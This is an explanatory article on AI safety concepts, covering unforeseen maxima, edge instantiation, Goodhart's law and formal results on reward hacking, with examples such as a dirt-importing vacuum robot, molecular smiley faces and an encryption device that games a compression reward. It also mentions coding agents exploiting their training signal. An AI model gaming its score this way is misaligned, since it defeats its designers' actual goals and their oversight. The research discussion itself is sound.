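# Edge instantiation, unforeseen maxima and the case for mild optimization

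## Proxies, maximizers and the two failure concepts

Unforeseen maxima and edge instantiation are two concepts from artificial intelligence (AI) safety research. Both describe what can go wrong when a powerful system maximizes a score that only stands in for what its designers want. An unforeseen maximum occurs when the best-scoring option is one the designers never thought of and would not want. Edge instantiation is the tendency of the best-scoring option to lie at a strange extreme of what is possible. Concern about both led researchers to look for "mild optimization", or ways to make an agent pursue a goal well enough without pushing it to the limit. In the mid-2010s the case for mild optimization rested mostly on thought experiments. Researchers have since added theorems, formal designs and experiments on trained systems.

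### Basic vocabulary

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) imagined an agent whose job is to vacuum a dirty floor, and suggested scoring it by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. In a footnote, they pointed out that a clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and earn a good score. The owner wants a clean floor, but weighing dirt is easier than measuring cleanliness.

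An agent, in this sense, is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Its option space is the set of courses of action open to it. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does after anything it might perceive. For a robot that works a whole shift, the options worth comparing are policies rather than single movements. A policy rarely guarantees its result, so each one has a probability distribution over outcomes, which describes what might happen and how likely each possibility is. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for better. The expected utility of a policy is the average of those numbers, weighted by their probabilities.

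Suppose the robot's utility is the grams of dirt it collects. If it just vacuums the floor, it collects 200 grams on an ordinary day and 400 on the day after a party. If the two kinds of day are equally likely, its expected utility is 300. If it first hauls in a sack of garden soil, it collects 5,000 grams nine times in ten and nothing the tenth time, when the sack jams in the door, for an expected utility of 4,500. A maximizer, which is an agent that picks the option with the highest expected utility, would therefore fetch the soil.

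The weight of the dirt is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what the designers care about. A clean floor is the true objective, which the proxy captures only in part. U denotes the proxy, V denotes the true objective, and E[U | π] is the average value of U when the agent follows policy π. The maximizer chooses the π that makes E[U | π] largest, while the designers care about E[V | π].

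*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets up the problem in much the same way, but its proxies can be less crude than a weight. For example, a proxy can be a neural network that developers fit to people's choices between pairs of outcomes, a common step in training language models. The paper's agent also knows its environment well. Like the robot with its sack of soil, it goes wrong because it is competent, and a less capable agent would do less damage.

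### The unforeseen maximum and edge instantiation

Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, defines the concept by comparing two sets of policies. A programmer considers the policies in a set N and concludes that one of them, π₁, scores highest on U. She also judges π₁ good by her own standard V, so she decides to build a U-maximizer. The AI, however, searches a set M, which includes π₁ but also a policy π₀ that she never considered, with E[U | π₀] greater than E[U | π₁]. If π₀ brings much less V than π₁, or does harm, she has a problem, even if she ranked every policy in N correctly. In the robot example, N contains various ways of vacuuming, π₁ is vacuuming thoroughly, and π₀ is the sack-of-soil policy.

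So an unforeseen maximum depends partly on what the designer can imagine. People asked to think of ways to reach a goal look for normal ways that they would like, and may never think of the odd and unpleasant ones. The problem gets worse when the agent searches more widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated this with chess in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015). A novice playing a strong chess program cannot imagine everything it might do on the board, but can be confident about what it will not do in the wider world. Such confidence is less justified the more domains an agent can act in.

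Edge instantiation concerns where maxima lie. In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky argued that for most utility functions people might write down or teach, the maximum sits at an edge of the option space that looks to us like a weird extreme. He credited the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the explanation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to drive unconstrained features to extreme values. The robot's score rises with the dirt it collects, and nothing in the score limits how much dirt enters the house. The highest-scoring policy is therefore to bring in as much soil as the motor, the door and eight hours allow, even if this ruins the carpet.

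"Collect dirt" covers many kinds of behaviour, and an agent that chose one at random might well surprise its owner. The ambiguity is a worse problem with a maximizer, because it always chooses an extreme of that range. Yudkowsky therefore expected the surprises to be systematic.

He classed edge instantiation as a special case of the unforeseen maximum, and a reader of the Arbital entry wondered whether the two were distinct at all. An unforeseen maximum need not be extreme. For example, a robot scored on how little dirt its camera detects might drape a cloth over the lens, which could surprise its designers. The difference affects which remedies would work. If the only problem were that designers failed to imagine some options, a longer list of options would do much to solve it. But if maxima tend to lie at edges, ruling out the worst option is likely to leave a new maximum at another edge.

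### Where the concepts come from, and what they assume

Both concepts narrow what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called "perverse instantiation" in *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI satisfies its final goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined it. One of his examples is an AI that makes people smile by paralysing their facial muscles. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to that part of the book, compares the pattern to much older stories about genies and King Midas.

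Bostrom argued that a very intelligent machine might know perfectly well what its programmers meant, but its goal would still be the one in the code. It would care about their meaning only so far as knowing it served that goal. The philosopher John Danaher set out this argument in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET).

Wolf-Brenner's *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions* objects to Bostrom's use of the word "intention", because people use AI largely to find solutions they had not thought of and so could not have intended. Its example is move 37 in the second game of the match in which the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo estimated the probability that a human would choose that move at one in 10,000. Its makers had not intended the move, yet it hardly counts as perverse. The objection is fair to Bostrom's wording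 but does not apply to the unforeseen maximum as Arbital defines it, which requires that the overlooked option also be poor by the designers' own standard. AlphaGo's move does not meet that condition, because in Go the proxy and the true objective are both winning.

Yudkowsky developed the narrower concepts on Arbital in 2015 and 2016. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the site's creators envisioned it as a successor to Wikipedia, and Yudkowsky wrote about a quarter of a million words for it. The project ended in 2017, and the team behind the discussion forum LessWrong later worked with MIRI to move the pages there. In his Arbital essays, Yudkowsky argued from imagined cases and called edge instantiation a hypothesized problem.

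He also named two premises it depends on. The first is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence does not fix goals, so a highly capable agent could pursue almost any end. If that were false, a capable enough maximizer might settle on what people really meant, whatever score they told it to maximize. The second is the complexity of human values, which means that no short formula captures everything people care about. If one did, designers could write it down in full, and the top-scoring strategy would be what they wanted, however extreme it was.

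Complexity does not lead to disaster by itself. A formula that left out a tenth of what people value might still deliver nine tenths of the benefit. Yudkowsky denied this in a passage that IEET quotes, arguing that dialing nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar. This is a further claim, usually called the fragility of value. Someone who thinks near misses usually do little harm can accept both premises and still not be very worried.

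Developers now train systems on human judgments instead of writing goals by hand, but this does not settle the matter. According to Arbital, a large learned function can also have its maximum where nobody looked, especially after the agent gains new abilities. Marklund and colleagues conclude that, under the conditions they assume, a safe objective, whether hand-written or learned, would require the designer to supply prohibitively large amounts of information about human preferences.

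### Goodhart's law and its four forms

The economist Charles Goodhart described a related problem in 1975. Writing about monetary policy, he remarked that any pattern found in past data tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant argued that this observation, now called Goodhart's law, covers at least four mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defined them more formally, and *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discussed what each would mean for an agent that has to trust a more capable successor. Garrabrant's running example is a basketball scout who uses height as a proxy for ability.

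Regressional Goodhart arises whenever the correlation between proxy and goal is less than perfect. Choosing a very tall player selects for ability and also for whatever else makes people tall. In the simplest model the proxy equals the true objective plus random noise, so a very high score probably owes something to both. Suppose the objective and the noise follow normal distributions with the same spread. Then a candidate who scores 10 points above average is, on average, only 5 points better than average. The scout will be disappointed, but a score of 10 still beats a score of 8, and Garrabrant's advice in this case is to go on picking the highest. (An early critic, in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, doubted that Goodhart's original law was about this at all.)

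Causal Goodhart comes from acting on a proxy that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but practising basketball does not make anyone taller. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain. Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own aims, such as a hopeful player who lies about his height. Demski and Garrabrant add that it can occur without an outside rival, because a large enough search may turn up options that contain strategies for gaming the proxy.

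Extremal Goodhart is the form closest to edge instantiation. A correlation between the proxy and the true objective that holds at ordinary values breaks down at extreme values of the proxy. Height, for example, may correlate with athletic ability in the ordinary range. But the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, grew to 2.72 metres (8 feet 11 inches) because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. The proxy may rest on too simple a model, which fits the ordinary range because the terms it omits become large only outside it. Or the world itself may work differently beyond some boundary, as when wind speed stops rising with height in the familiar way above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

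Garrabrant's mathematical example shows how a proxy that is correlated with true value can stop predicting it near the limit of what is possible. Each option is a point on a plane, with its proxy score on one axis and its true value on the other, both measured in standard deviations from the average. The points cluster along a rising diagonal because the two are correlated, but only points inside a large circle around the average are possible. With a correlation of 0.8 and a radius of 5, options with a proxy score of 3 have an average true value of about 2.4, as the correlation predicts. At a proxy score of 4.9, the correlation would predict about 3.9, but the circle is so narrow there that no possible option has a true value above 1. At the maximum proxy score of 5, the true value is exactly average. An agent that compares a few options, or a few thousand, does better on both measures as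 it searches harder, but with enough search it reaches the edge of the circle and loses the gains in true value.

Demski and Garrabrant find this form alarming because it may come with little or no warning. Weak optimization stays in the range where the proxy works, so tests of a weak agent can look fine. Demski and Garrabrant also suggest that as optimization power increases, the regressional form tends to appear first, followed by the causal, extremal and adversarial forms. Researchers still use the four names, as *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) does, but not always in the same sense. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which deals with AI agents that write code, uses "regressional" for cases where a correlation breaks under hard optimization, which are closer to the extremal form in Garrabrant's scheme.

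### Stopping short

Regressional and extremal error call for opposite responses. If regressional error is the only problem, an agent that held back would only do worse. For extremal error, *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends an option with a high proxy value, but not so high that it leads to situations unlike those in which people learned the proxy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes a similar distinction between a "weak" regime, in which further optimization of the proxy becomes useless, and a "strong" one, in which it does harm. Which regime applies depends on how often very large errors in the proxy occur.

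If the maximum of a proxy is dangerous, it is still unclear whether anyone can build an agent that stops short of it, and whether stopping short would help. Building such an agent requires a precise definition of stopping short. Demski and Garrabrant ask how to express "optimizing too hard" in decision-theoretic terms, and one proposed answer is the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random among the better options. Stopping short may not help, because a policy with a merely adequate proxy score can still be bad by the true objective, as Arbital's writers concede.

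## Smiling faces and data compression: two proposals with a maximum nobody expected

The vacuuming robot is invented, but AI researchers have proposed goals for advanced machines that drew the same kind of objection. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed human happiness, and in 2009 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed progress in compressing data. Yudkowsky replied to each with an option the proposer had not mentioned, which would score far higher than the behaviour the proposer hoped for. Nobody had built either machine, so both disputes rest on argument alone.

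### Happiness and the tiny smiley faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, rejected Isaac Asimov's idea of governing robots by laws, because laws are ambiguous and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give machines emotions instead, above all love for humans. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines, which would be rewarded when people were happy and penalized when they were not.

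Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list in May 2003 that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy this goal too. Hibbard (2003) quoted the message in his answer. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky gave the example its familiar form, in which an AI trained to make humans smile covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces. By 2006, he had the AI covering the galaxy instead. These later versions mention only smiles, but Hibbard had proposed a broader goal.

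The faces are tiny because the imagined score depends on how many there are. Suppose the AI gets one point for every smiling face its recognizer detects, and has a fixed amount of matter. A face of width d uses matter in proportion to d³, so the number of faces the AI can make is proportional to 1/d³. Halving the width multiplies the score by eight. Shrinking the faces from 20 centimetres to a thousandth of a millimetre multiplies it by eight quadrillion. A large face earns no extra points, and neither does a living person behind it, so the best width is the smallest one the recognizer can still detect. Size is one of the unconstrained features that, in Russell's explanation, maximization drives to an extreme.

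An AI with this goal could behave well for a long time. While it is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, and its developers would take the results as confirmation that the goal works. Yudkowsky repeated this point in his answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), where the trouble starts only once the AI can build things out of molecules.

### Hibbard's answers

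Hibbard (2006) replied by email that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer that was more accurate than human observers and would not be fooled by tiny pictures. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

Yudkowsky (2006) answered that "The AI *is* the code", so there is no separate AI that looks over the program and rejects it if it does the wrong thing. He also distinguished telling a smiley from a face, which is easy because the two images contain different pixels, from deciding whether both count as "smile", which the images alone do not settle. Hibbard had treated these as one ability.

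*Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky's essay on the dispute, illustrates this with a small training set. The positive examples are three smiles, and the negative ones are frowns, cats, a boat and a car. The mature AI then encounters a molecular smiley face. Two rules fit every label the trainers supplied, but only one of them counts the molecular face as a smile. Which rule the AI has learned depends on how it generalizes, and more computing power would not change that.

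Hibbard (2006) thought this underrated how much people agree. Humans rely on shared classifications, and almost everyone would say that a tiny molecular face is not a human. A machine rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications would learn to say so too. He had proposed a similar design in 2004, in which a recognizer keeps learning and is rewarded when the humans it currently recognizes agree with it. Yudkowsky objected that the AI might then manufacture the agreement, for instance by building molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

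Hibbard (2006) also argued that, for a fairer test, critics should assume the machine has features such as recognizing human emotions as well as any person does and assigning the dead the lowest possible happiness, so that killing unhappy people would not raise the score. The machine should also combine people's happiness by a method like averaging, which does not reward larger numbers. If the score is an average, a quintillion tiny faces are worth no more than one, so the machine gains nothing by making more of them.

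But an average has a maximum too, and in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard acknowledged that his AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He still held that the smiley-face argument was mistaken, but said that his admission of the "true error" made that argument moot. *Magical Categories* had come close to the same conclusion. Yudkowsky wrote there that a powerful AI with a perfect concept of a human smile would still wire people's faces into a permanent one. Hibbard had a good case against the example, but he came to accept a version of the general complaint.

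He published his repair in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) and expanded it in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It changes whose standards the AI uses. In the faulty design, the AI rates a possible future by how the people in that future would value their lives, so it can raise the rating by changing the people. In the new design, it uses how people as they are now would value those future lives, so it gains nothing by altering anyone's standards later. The AI learns a model of each living person, and each model explores a simulation of the future and rates what it finds from 0 to 1. The 2012 paper also counts only people alive at the start, which removes any reason to create new humans who are easy to please.

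Hibbard (2019) still stood by this design and noted that it resembles the proposals in Russell's book *Human Compatible*. The design rules out one bad maximum, but the ratings remain a proxy. Each simulated visit covers only a short time, and a wide enough search might find a future that merely looks good to visitors.

### Compression and the encrypted zeros

Schmidhuber, of the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, spoke about "compression progress" at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. According to Arbital, which criticizes the proposal, he held that no utility function would be better or more moral than one that rewards an AI for progress in compressing what it senses. Schmidhuber's own *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) presents the idea as a principle of how intelligent agents "function or should function", and also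 allows for external rewards.

Compressing data means describing it in fewer bits, which is possible when the data contains a pattern. Suppose an agent stores everything it observes. Yesterday its best description of the record took L₁ bits. Today it noticed a new pattern and can describe the same record in L₂ bits. Its reward is the difference, L₁ − L₂. The agent gets no reward for observing a solid white wall, which it could compress from the start, or television static, which has no pattern to find. The reward comes from data that looks random until the agent discovers its regularity. A physicist who finds one law behind thousands of measurements gets this kind of reward, and Schmidhuber thought people also get it from art, music and jokes.

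In the question period, Yudkowsky suggested an easier source of compression gains. The AI could build a device that picks a secret key at random, uses it to encrypt a long string of zeros, and shows the AI the result. Well-encrypted data looks random, so the AI needs about a million bits to store a million encrypted bits. When the device reveals the key, the AI can describe the whole string as "zeros, encrypted with this key", which takes perhaps a thousand bits, for a gain of about 999,000 bits. The device can then pick a new key and repeat the process. The device has to choose the keys because if the AI already knew them, it could compress the data on arrival and would gain nothing from the reveal.

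An agent could not score much better than it does with this device, because it cannot save more bits than it takes in, and the device lets it save nearly all of them. Scientific data allows smaller savings because it contains a lot of real noise, which no theory can compress.

### The schema, step by step

Schmidhuber's case closely fits Arbital's schema for unforeseen maxima. The proxy U is the number of bits saved. The true objective V is whatever Schmidhuber valued in the outcome, such as understanding the universe and making beautiful things. N is the set of policies he considered.

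He first judged that π₁, "do art and science", had the highest expected proxy score of the policies in N. He then judged that, by his own standard, π₁ would deliver most of the V anyone could hope for. He may well have been right both times. His mistake was to conclude that an AI that maximizes U will therefore do art and science. The AI chooses from the larger set M, which also contains π₀, the encrypting device.

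Suppose, for illustration, that the AI's senses take in a billion bits a day, and that art and science reveal patterns that save 1% of them. Then E[U | π₁] is 10 million bits a day. If the device fills the AI's senses with encrypted zeros and reveals a short key every evening, E[U | π₀] is close to a billion. A device that broke down every other day would still save about fifty times as many bits as art and science. But E[V | π₀] is about zero, because the AI only watches a machine encrypt and decrypt zeros.

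The schema also explains why testing may not help. If N stands for the options an AI has during development, rather than the ones its designer thought of, the same reasoning describes an AI that behaves well in the laboratory and badly after it gains new abilities. Arbital calls this a context disaster. For example, a compression-seeking AI might spend its time on astronomy until it could build an encrypting device.

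Forbidding encryption would not solve the problem, because a device could earn nearly the same reward by producing pseudorandom numbers, which look like static but follow from a short starting number called a seed, and then revealing the seed. A year after the talk, Looks (2010) published a milder form of the complaint in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* and credited it to someone named Rayhawk. Looks noted that not everything that is "interesting" by Schmidhuber's definition is interesting to humans.

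### Why designers might overlook such options

Arbital conjectures that Schmidhuber missed the encrypting device because people look for normal plans that they like. The device was weird and, by his own standards, worthless, so on this account he never worked out its U.

If this is right, N is a biased sample of M. Almost any proxy could pass a designer's check against the options that come to mind, because the options on which it fails have already dropped out.

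Yudkowsky described an early version of the idea in his 2006 email to Hibbard. He wrote that people use all their intelligence to find things that fit their own goals, so they come to judge how stupid something is by how far it is from those goals. A galaxy of smiley faces then looks like a mistake that no intelligent machine would make. He said he had been stuck in this way of thinking for some years himself.

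Only a handful of anecdotes support the conjecture, and Hibbard's fits it poorly. In 2001 he warned that a machine told to maximize average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, which is the sort of option he should have overlooked if the conjecture is right. A failure of imagination also cannot explain why he rejected the smiley-face scenario when Yudkowsky described it to him. Arbital's writers have a separate name, the "apple pie problem", for an attachment to a noble goal that makes such criticism hard to accept. *Fake Utility Functions*, an essay on people who propose one simple goal for an AI, asks why they would look for objections to a theory they love.

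These explanations are hard to tell apart, since both predict that an outsider looking for flaws will find them sooner than the author will. Yudkowsky came up with the encrypting device within a single question period. Designers can therefore partly protect themselves by asking other people to attack a proposed goal. This protection weakens as the AI becomes able to search more widely than the critics can.

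### Learned faces and the faces that score highest

Machines have since become much better at learning from examples than Yudkowsky expected in 2008. *Magical Categories* mocked the idea of training a neural network on winning and losing chess games so that it could generate winning moves. Eight years later, AlphaGo included a network that had learned to propose moves from expert games and then from playing against itself. Without looking ahead, this network won 85% of its games against a strong Go program.

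In 2022 the researcher Katja Grace used human faces to argue that people may exaggerate the risk of a machine leaving something out when it learns human values. Networks trained on photographs generate faces that look right, even though nobody can write down a formula for a face and someone might have expected a machine's version to lack something essential. Perhaps networks can learn human values from examples too.

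Her critics replied that she was comparing two different tasks. A face generator produces typical faces, while a maximizer would use its learned concept as a score and look for whatever scores highest. Even when the concept is very accurate, the highest scorer can be something other than a face. There are 2^65,536 possible 256-by-256-pixel black-and-white images, so a recognizer that misjudged only one in a trillion would still misjudge about 2^65,496 of them. Someone who drew a few thousand images from the generator would probably see none of these mistakes, but a search through all possible images would return a mistake if even one scored higher than every real face.

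The numbers do not prove that such an image exists, since all the mistakes might have low scores. But in practice, searches of this kind turn up strange images. DeepDream, a program that alters a picture to strengthen a network's response to it, became known for its nightmarish results.

Grace's example is therefore good evidence against one old reason for pessimism, that machines could not learn a complicated human concept from examples. On that question Hibbard was closer to the truth than his critic. But Grace's example does not show that a learned concept is safe to maximize. Developers can keep correcting the recognizer as the search finds its mistakes, much as Hibbard proposed in 2004, but this works only while the people correcting it can tell a good result from one made to look good.

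### Agents that do not look for the maximum

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, questioned a different step in 2022. He argued that an agent need not search for whatever maximizes an evaluator, even if evaluations influence what it does. Hibbard had described an example in 2003, in his reply about the mannequins. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, yet "not for a second" did he consider replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. A recording might well have produced more of the sound, but he was not searching for the best source of it. He thought of things that might make his wife happy, and the sound had helped teach him to care about her happiness.

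Humans show that an agent can learn from an imperfect signal without spending its life exploiting it, though some people do pursue a pleasant feeling directly, with drugs, and do great harm to everything else they value. Turner's argument also doesn't show that ordinary training will produce agents that avoid exploiting their signal. Yudkowsky had argued that the extreme results may return if even one stage of an agent's thinking ranks options and takes the top one. Training can also find exploits, because a method that reinforces whatever earns a high score will reinforce an exploit that the agent stumbles on by accident, as some developers of coding agents have found.

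The original argument thus applies most directly to a system that compares a very wide range of plans by a single score and carries out the highest-scoring one. Hibbard's and Schmidhuber's machines were both of this type, at least as Yudkowsky understood them. The argument is weak when applied to a system that only imitates, such as an unguided face generator.

Many systems lie somewhere between the two. Some image generators, for example, combine a classifier that steers the picture towards a higher score for matching a request with a model of what pictures usually look like, which keeps the result close to its training pictures. Without the model, the nightmarish images return. But such a system is limited by its training pictures. If they had contained no faces, it would probably struggle to draw a good one, however well the classifier could recognize it.

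## When maximizing a proxy provably harms the goal behind it

Finding a bad maximum for happiness or data compression doesn't show that other goals have one. A general case against maximizing proxies needs an argument that applies to any goal. Several theorems supply parts of such an argument, but each depends on conditions that may not hold in the world.

### Russell's observation

Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimizing a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very undesirable.

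The word "often" in Russell's sentence matters because an optimizer has no reason to move a variable that doesn't affect its objective. It pushes a variable to an extreme when doing so helps the objective, usually because both draw on the same limited resource. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an essay on that sentence, calls the claim "not immediately obvious". The essay suggests that the claim is probably right when maximizing takes variables to values nobody would encounter naturally, but might not hold when they only need to take plausible values.

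*If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what’s the problem?* makes the stronger claim that the best solution to any given problem tends to lie at the extremes, and cites a theorem of linear programming in support. In linear programming, the objective and all the limits are linear. If the possible solutions form a region with corners and a best solution exists, then at least one corner is a best solution. But a corner need not be strange or harmful. A baker who has flour for 100 loaves and earns the same on each one does best to bake all 100, which is a corner.

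### A hundred hours

Suppose an agent divides 100 hours between output x and rest r. The true value is x times r, because a person benefits little from output when too tired to enjoy it, or from rest with nothing to live on. The proxy is x alone.

Since r = 100 − x, the true value is x(100 − x). It rises with the proxy at first, from 900 at 10 hours of output to 1,600 at 20 hours and a maximum of 2,500 at 50 hours. After that, the true value falls as the proxy keeps rising. It is back to 1,600 at 80 hours and is 0 at the proxy's maximum, x = 100. Each hour of output adds 1 to the proxy, but the 11th hour adds 79 to the true value and the 91st subtracts 81.

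Maximizing the proxy reduces rest, even though the proxy contains no instruction to do so, because extra hours of output can only come from rest. Someone who had tried every split up to 50 hours would have found that more output always meant more value, which is how the extremal form of Goodhart's law goes unnoticed.

The harm also depends on how people combine the two goods. If the true value were x + r/2 instead, it would equal 50 + x/2, which is highest at x = 100. Maximizing output would still drive rest to zero, but that would be the best split. Russell's observation can therefore hold without any harm, so a theorem about harm needs some condition on what people value.

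### An incomplete proxy under a resource limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) found such a condition in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the state of the world by L numbers, called attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if a cost function C, which also rises with each attribute, is at most zero. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

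The person cannot list all L attributes for a robot, so the proxy includes only J of them. The robot improves the proxy step by step until it is as close as possible to its highest attainable value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the robot works.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of these four values. Their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement, because well-being is very hard to measure.

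Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none can fall below zero. True utility is 16. As the system shifts resources to the attributes in the proxy, all four reach 5 and utility reaches 20, the highest possible. But the system keeps shifting resources until the proxy reaches its maximum, where revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being are zero, and utility is about 14.1, lower than at the start.

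Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove a version of Russell's observation. If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. They point out that this result is unsurprising and may not be bad, as x + r/2 illustrates.

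For any level of true utility u, however low, maximizing any incomplete proxy takes true utility down to u or lower if two further conditions hold. First, the set of possible states with true utility of at least u must be compact, meaning that it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, states far enough away in any direction are either impossible or have true utility below u. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

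A possible state is acceptable if its utility is at least u. The acceptable states form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy score among them. From that state, the robot can lower an omitted attribute a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. The new state is possible and has a higher score than any acceptable state, so a robot that maximizes the proxy must end up in an unacceptable state. The floor matters because the proof requires room to lower the omitted attribute.

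Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a form of diminishing returns is enough to meet the compactness requirement. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. If each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, and some technical conditions hold, the set of acceptable states is compact. The value x + r/2 does not have these diminishing returns, because the hundredth hour of output adds as much as the first.

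The theorem holds for any incomplete proxy, whichever attributes it includes. Its conditions are also necessary. Without compactness, a robot can maximize some incomplete proxy while true utility keeps returning to u or above. But the floors limit the loss, so utility can become "arbitrarily low" only if attributes can fall arbitrarily far. The model also assumes that all attributes compete for resources. A real recommender whose users leave when they are miserable would lose revenue by neglecting their well-being, but the cost function can't represent one attribute helping another in this way. The theorem also doesn't cover a proxy that includes everything people value but weights some of it incorrectly.

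### Two remedies

One remedy is to forbid the robot to change anything the proxy omits. The omitted attributes then stay fixed, so every gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility. In the 100-hour example, suppose the robot starts with 30 hours of output, 50 of rest and 20 idle. If it must leave rest alone, it can increase output only by using the idle hours, and using all of them raises the true value from 1,500 to 2,500. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to make a robot leave alone a large set of things that nobody has listed for it.

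The other remedy is to let a person change the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the robot destroys a great deal of some good the proxy omits, for a minute gain in the proxy, before anyone can react. The safest course is then to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices omitted goods only as much as increasing the proxy requires. If the person then puts the most sensitive attributes into the proxy, small increases in the proxy also increase true utility.

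For someone with 20 hours of output and 80 of rest, an extra hour of output is worth more than the hour of rest it replaces, so output is the right proxy for now. At 50 hours of output, an extra hour of either is worth the same, so the person should stop the agent. Someone who starts at 90 hours of output should use rest as the proxy. This works only if the agent changes the world slowly enough for the person to react and does not interfere with the person's ability to change its goal.

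Neither remedy alone is guaranteed to reach the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining them does, if utility and costs have suitably regular shapes. At each step the proxy contains the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the robot trades one against the other while holding everything else fixed, until no trade helps. The person has to know which attributes matter most at every step, but never has to write down the whole utility function at once.

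### Proxies that can never mislead

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine what happens when an agent fully maximizes a proxy. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask whether increasing a proxy can ever make things worse, even without reaching the maximum. Their reward functions assign a number to each action in each situation. A policy's value is its expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less.

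"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" defines two reward functions as hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise they are unhackable, and moving to a policy with a higher proxy value can never lower the true value. Ties do not count as opposite orders, so an unhackable proxy may ignore some differences that matter.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean. No set of rooms scores higher than another on this proxy while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Roughly, a designer can leave details out if all of them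 together matter less than any single thing the proxy includes.

Even the good proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot rolls a die, cleans the whole house on a six, and otherwise cleans nothing. On average it scores 1/2 by the owner's standard and 1/3 on the proxy. Cleaning just the kitchen scores 1 by the owner's standard and 0 on the proxy. The proxy therefore ranks rolling the die above cleaning the kitchen, even though rolling the die is worse by the owner's standard.

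Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Neither case is very useful, because a proxy that ranks policies perfectly already captures the true objective, and a constant proxy gives no guidance.

The argument is simplest for agents that can toss a coin at the start and stick to the result. Suppose two reward functions are unhackable and neither is constant. Some policy is best on both, and another is worst on both. Let the agent play the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture's value rises steadily from the lowest to the highest on each function. For any other policy π, one λ gives a mixture that ties with π on the true reward, and one λ gives a mixture that ties with it on the proxy. If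 these two λs differ, the mixture halfway between them beats π on one function and loses to it on the other, which contradicts the assumption that the functions are unhackable. So the two λs must be equal for every π, and the two functions rank all policies alike. In the cleaning example, the kitchen-only policy ties with the mixture at λ = 1/3 on the true reward and at λ = 0 on the proxy, and the die is the mixture halfway between.

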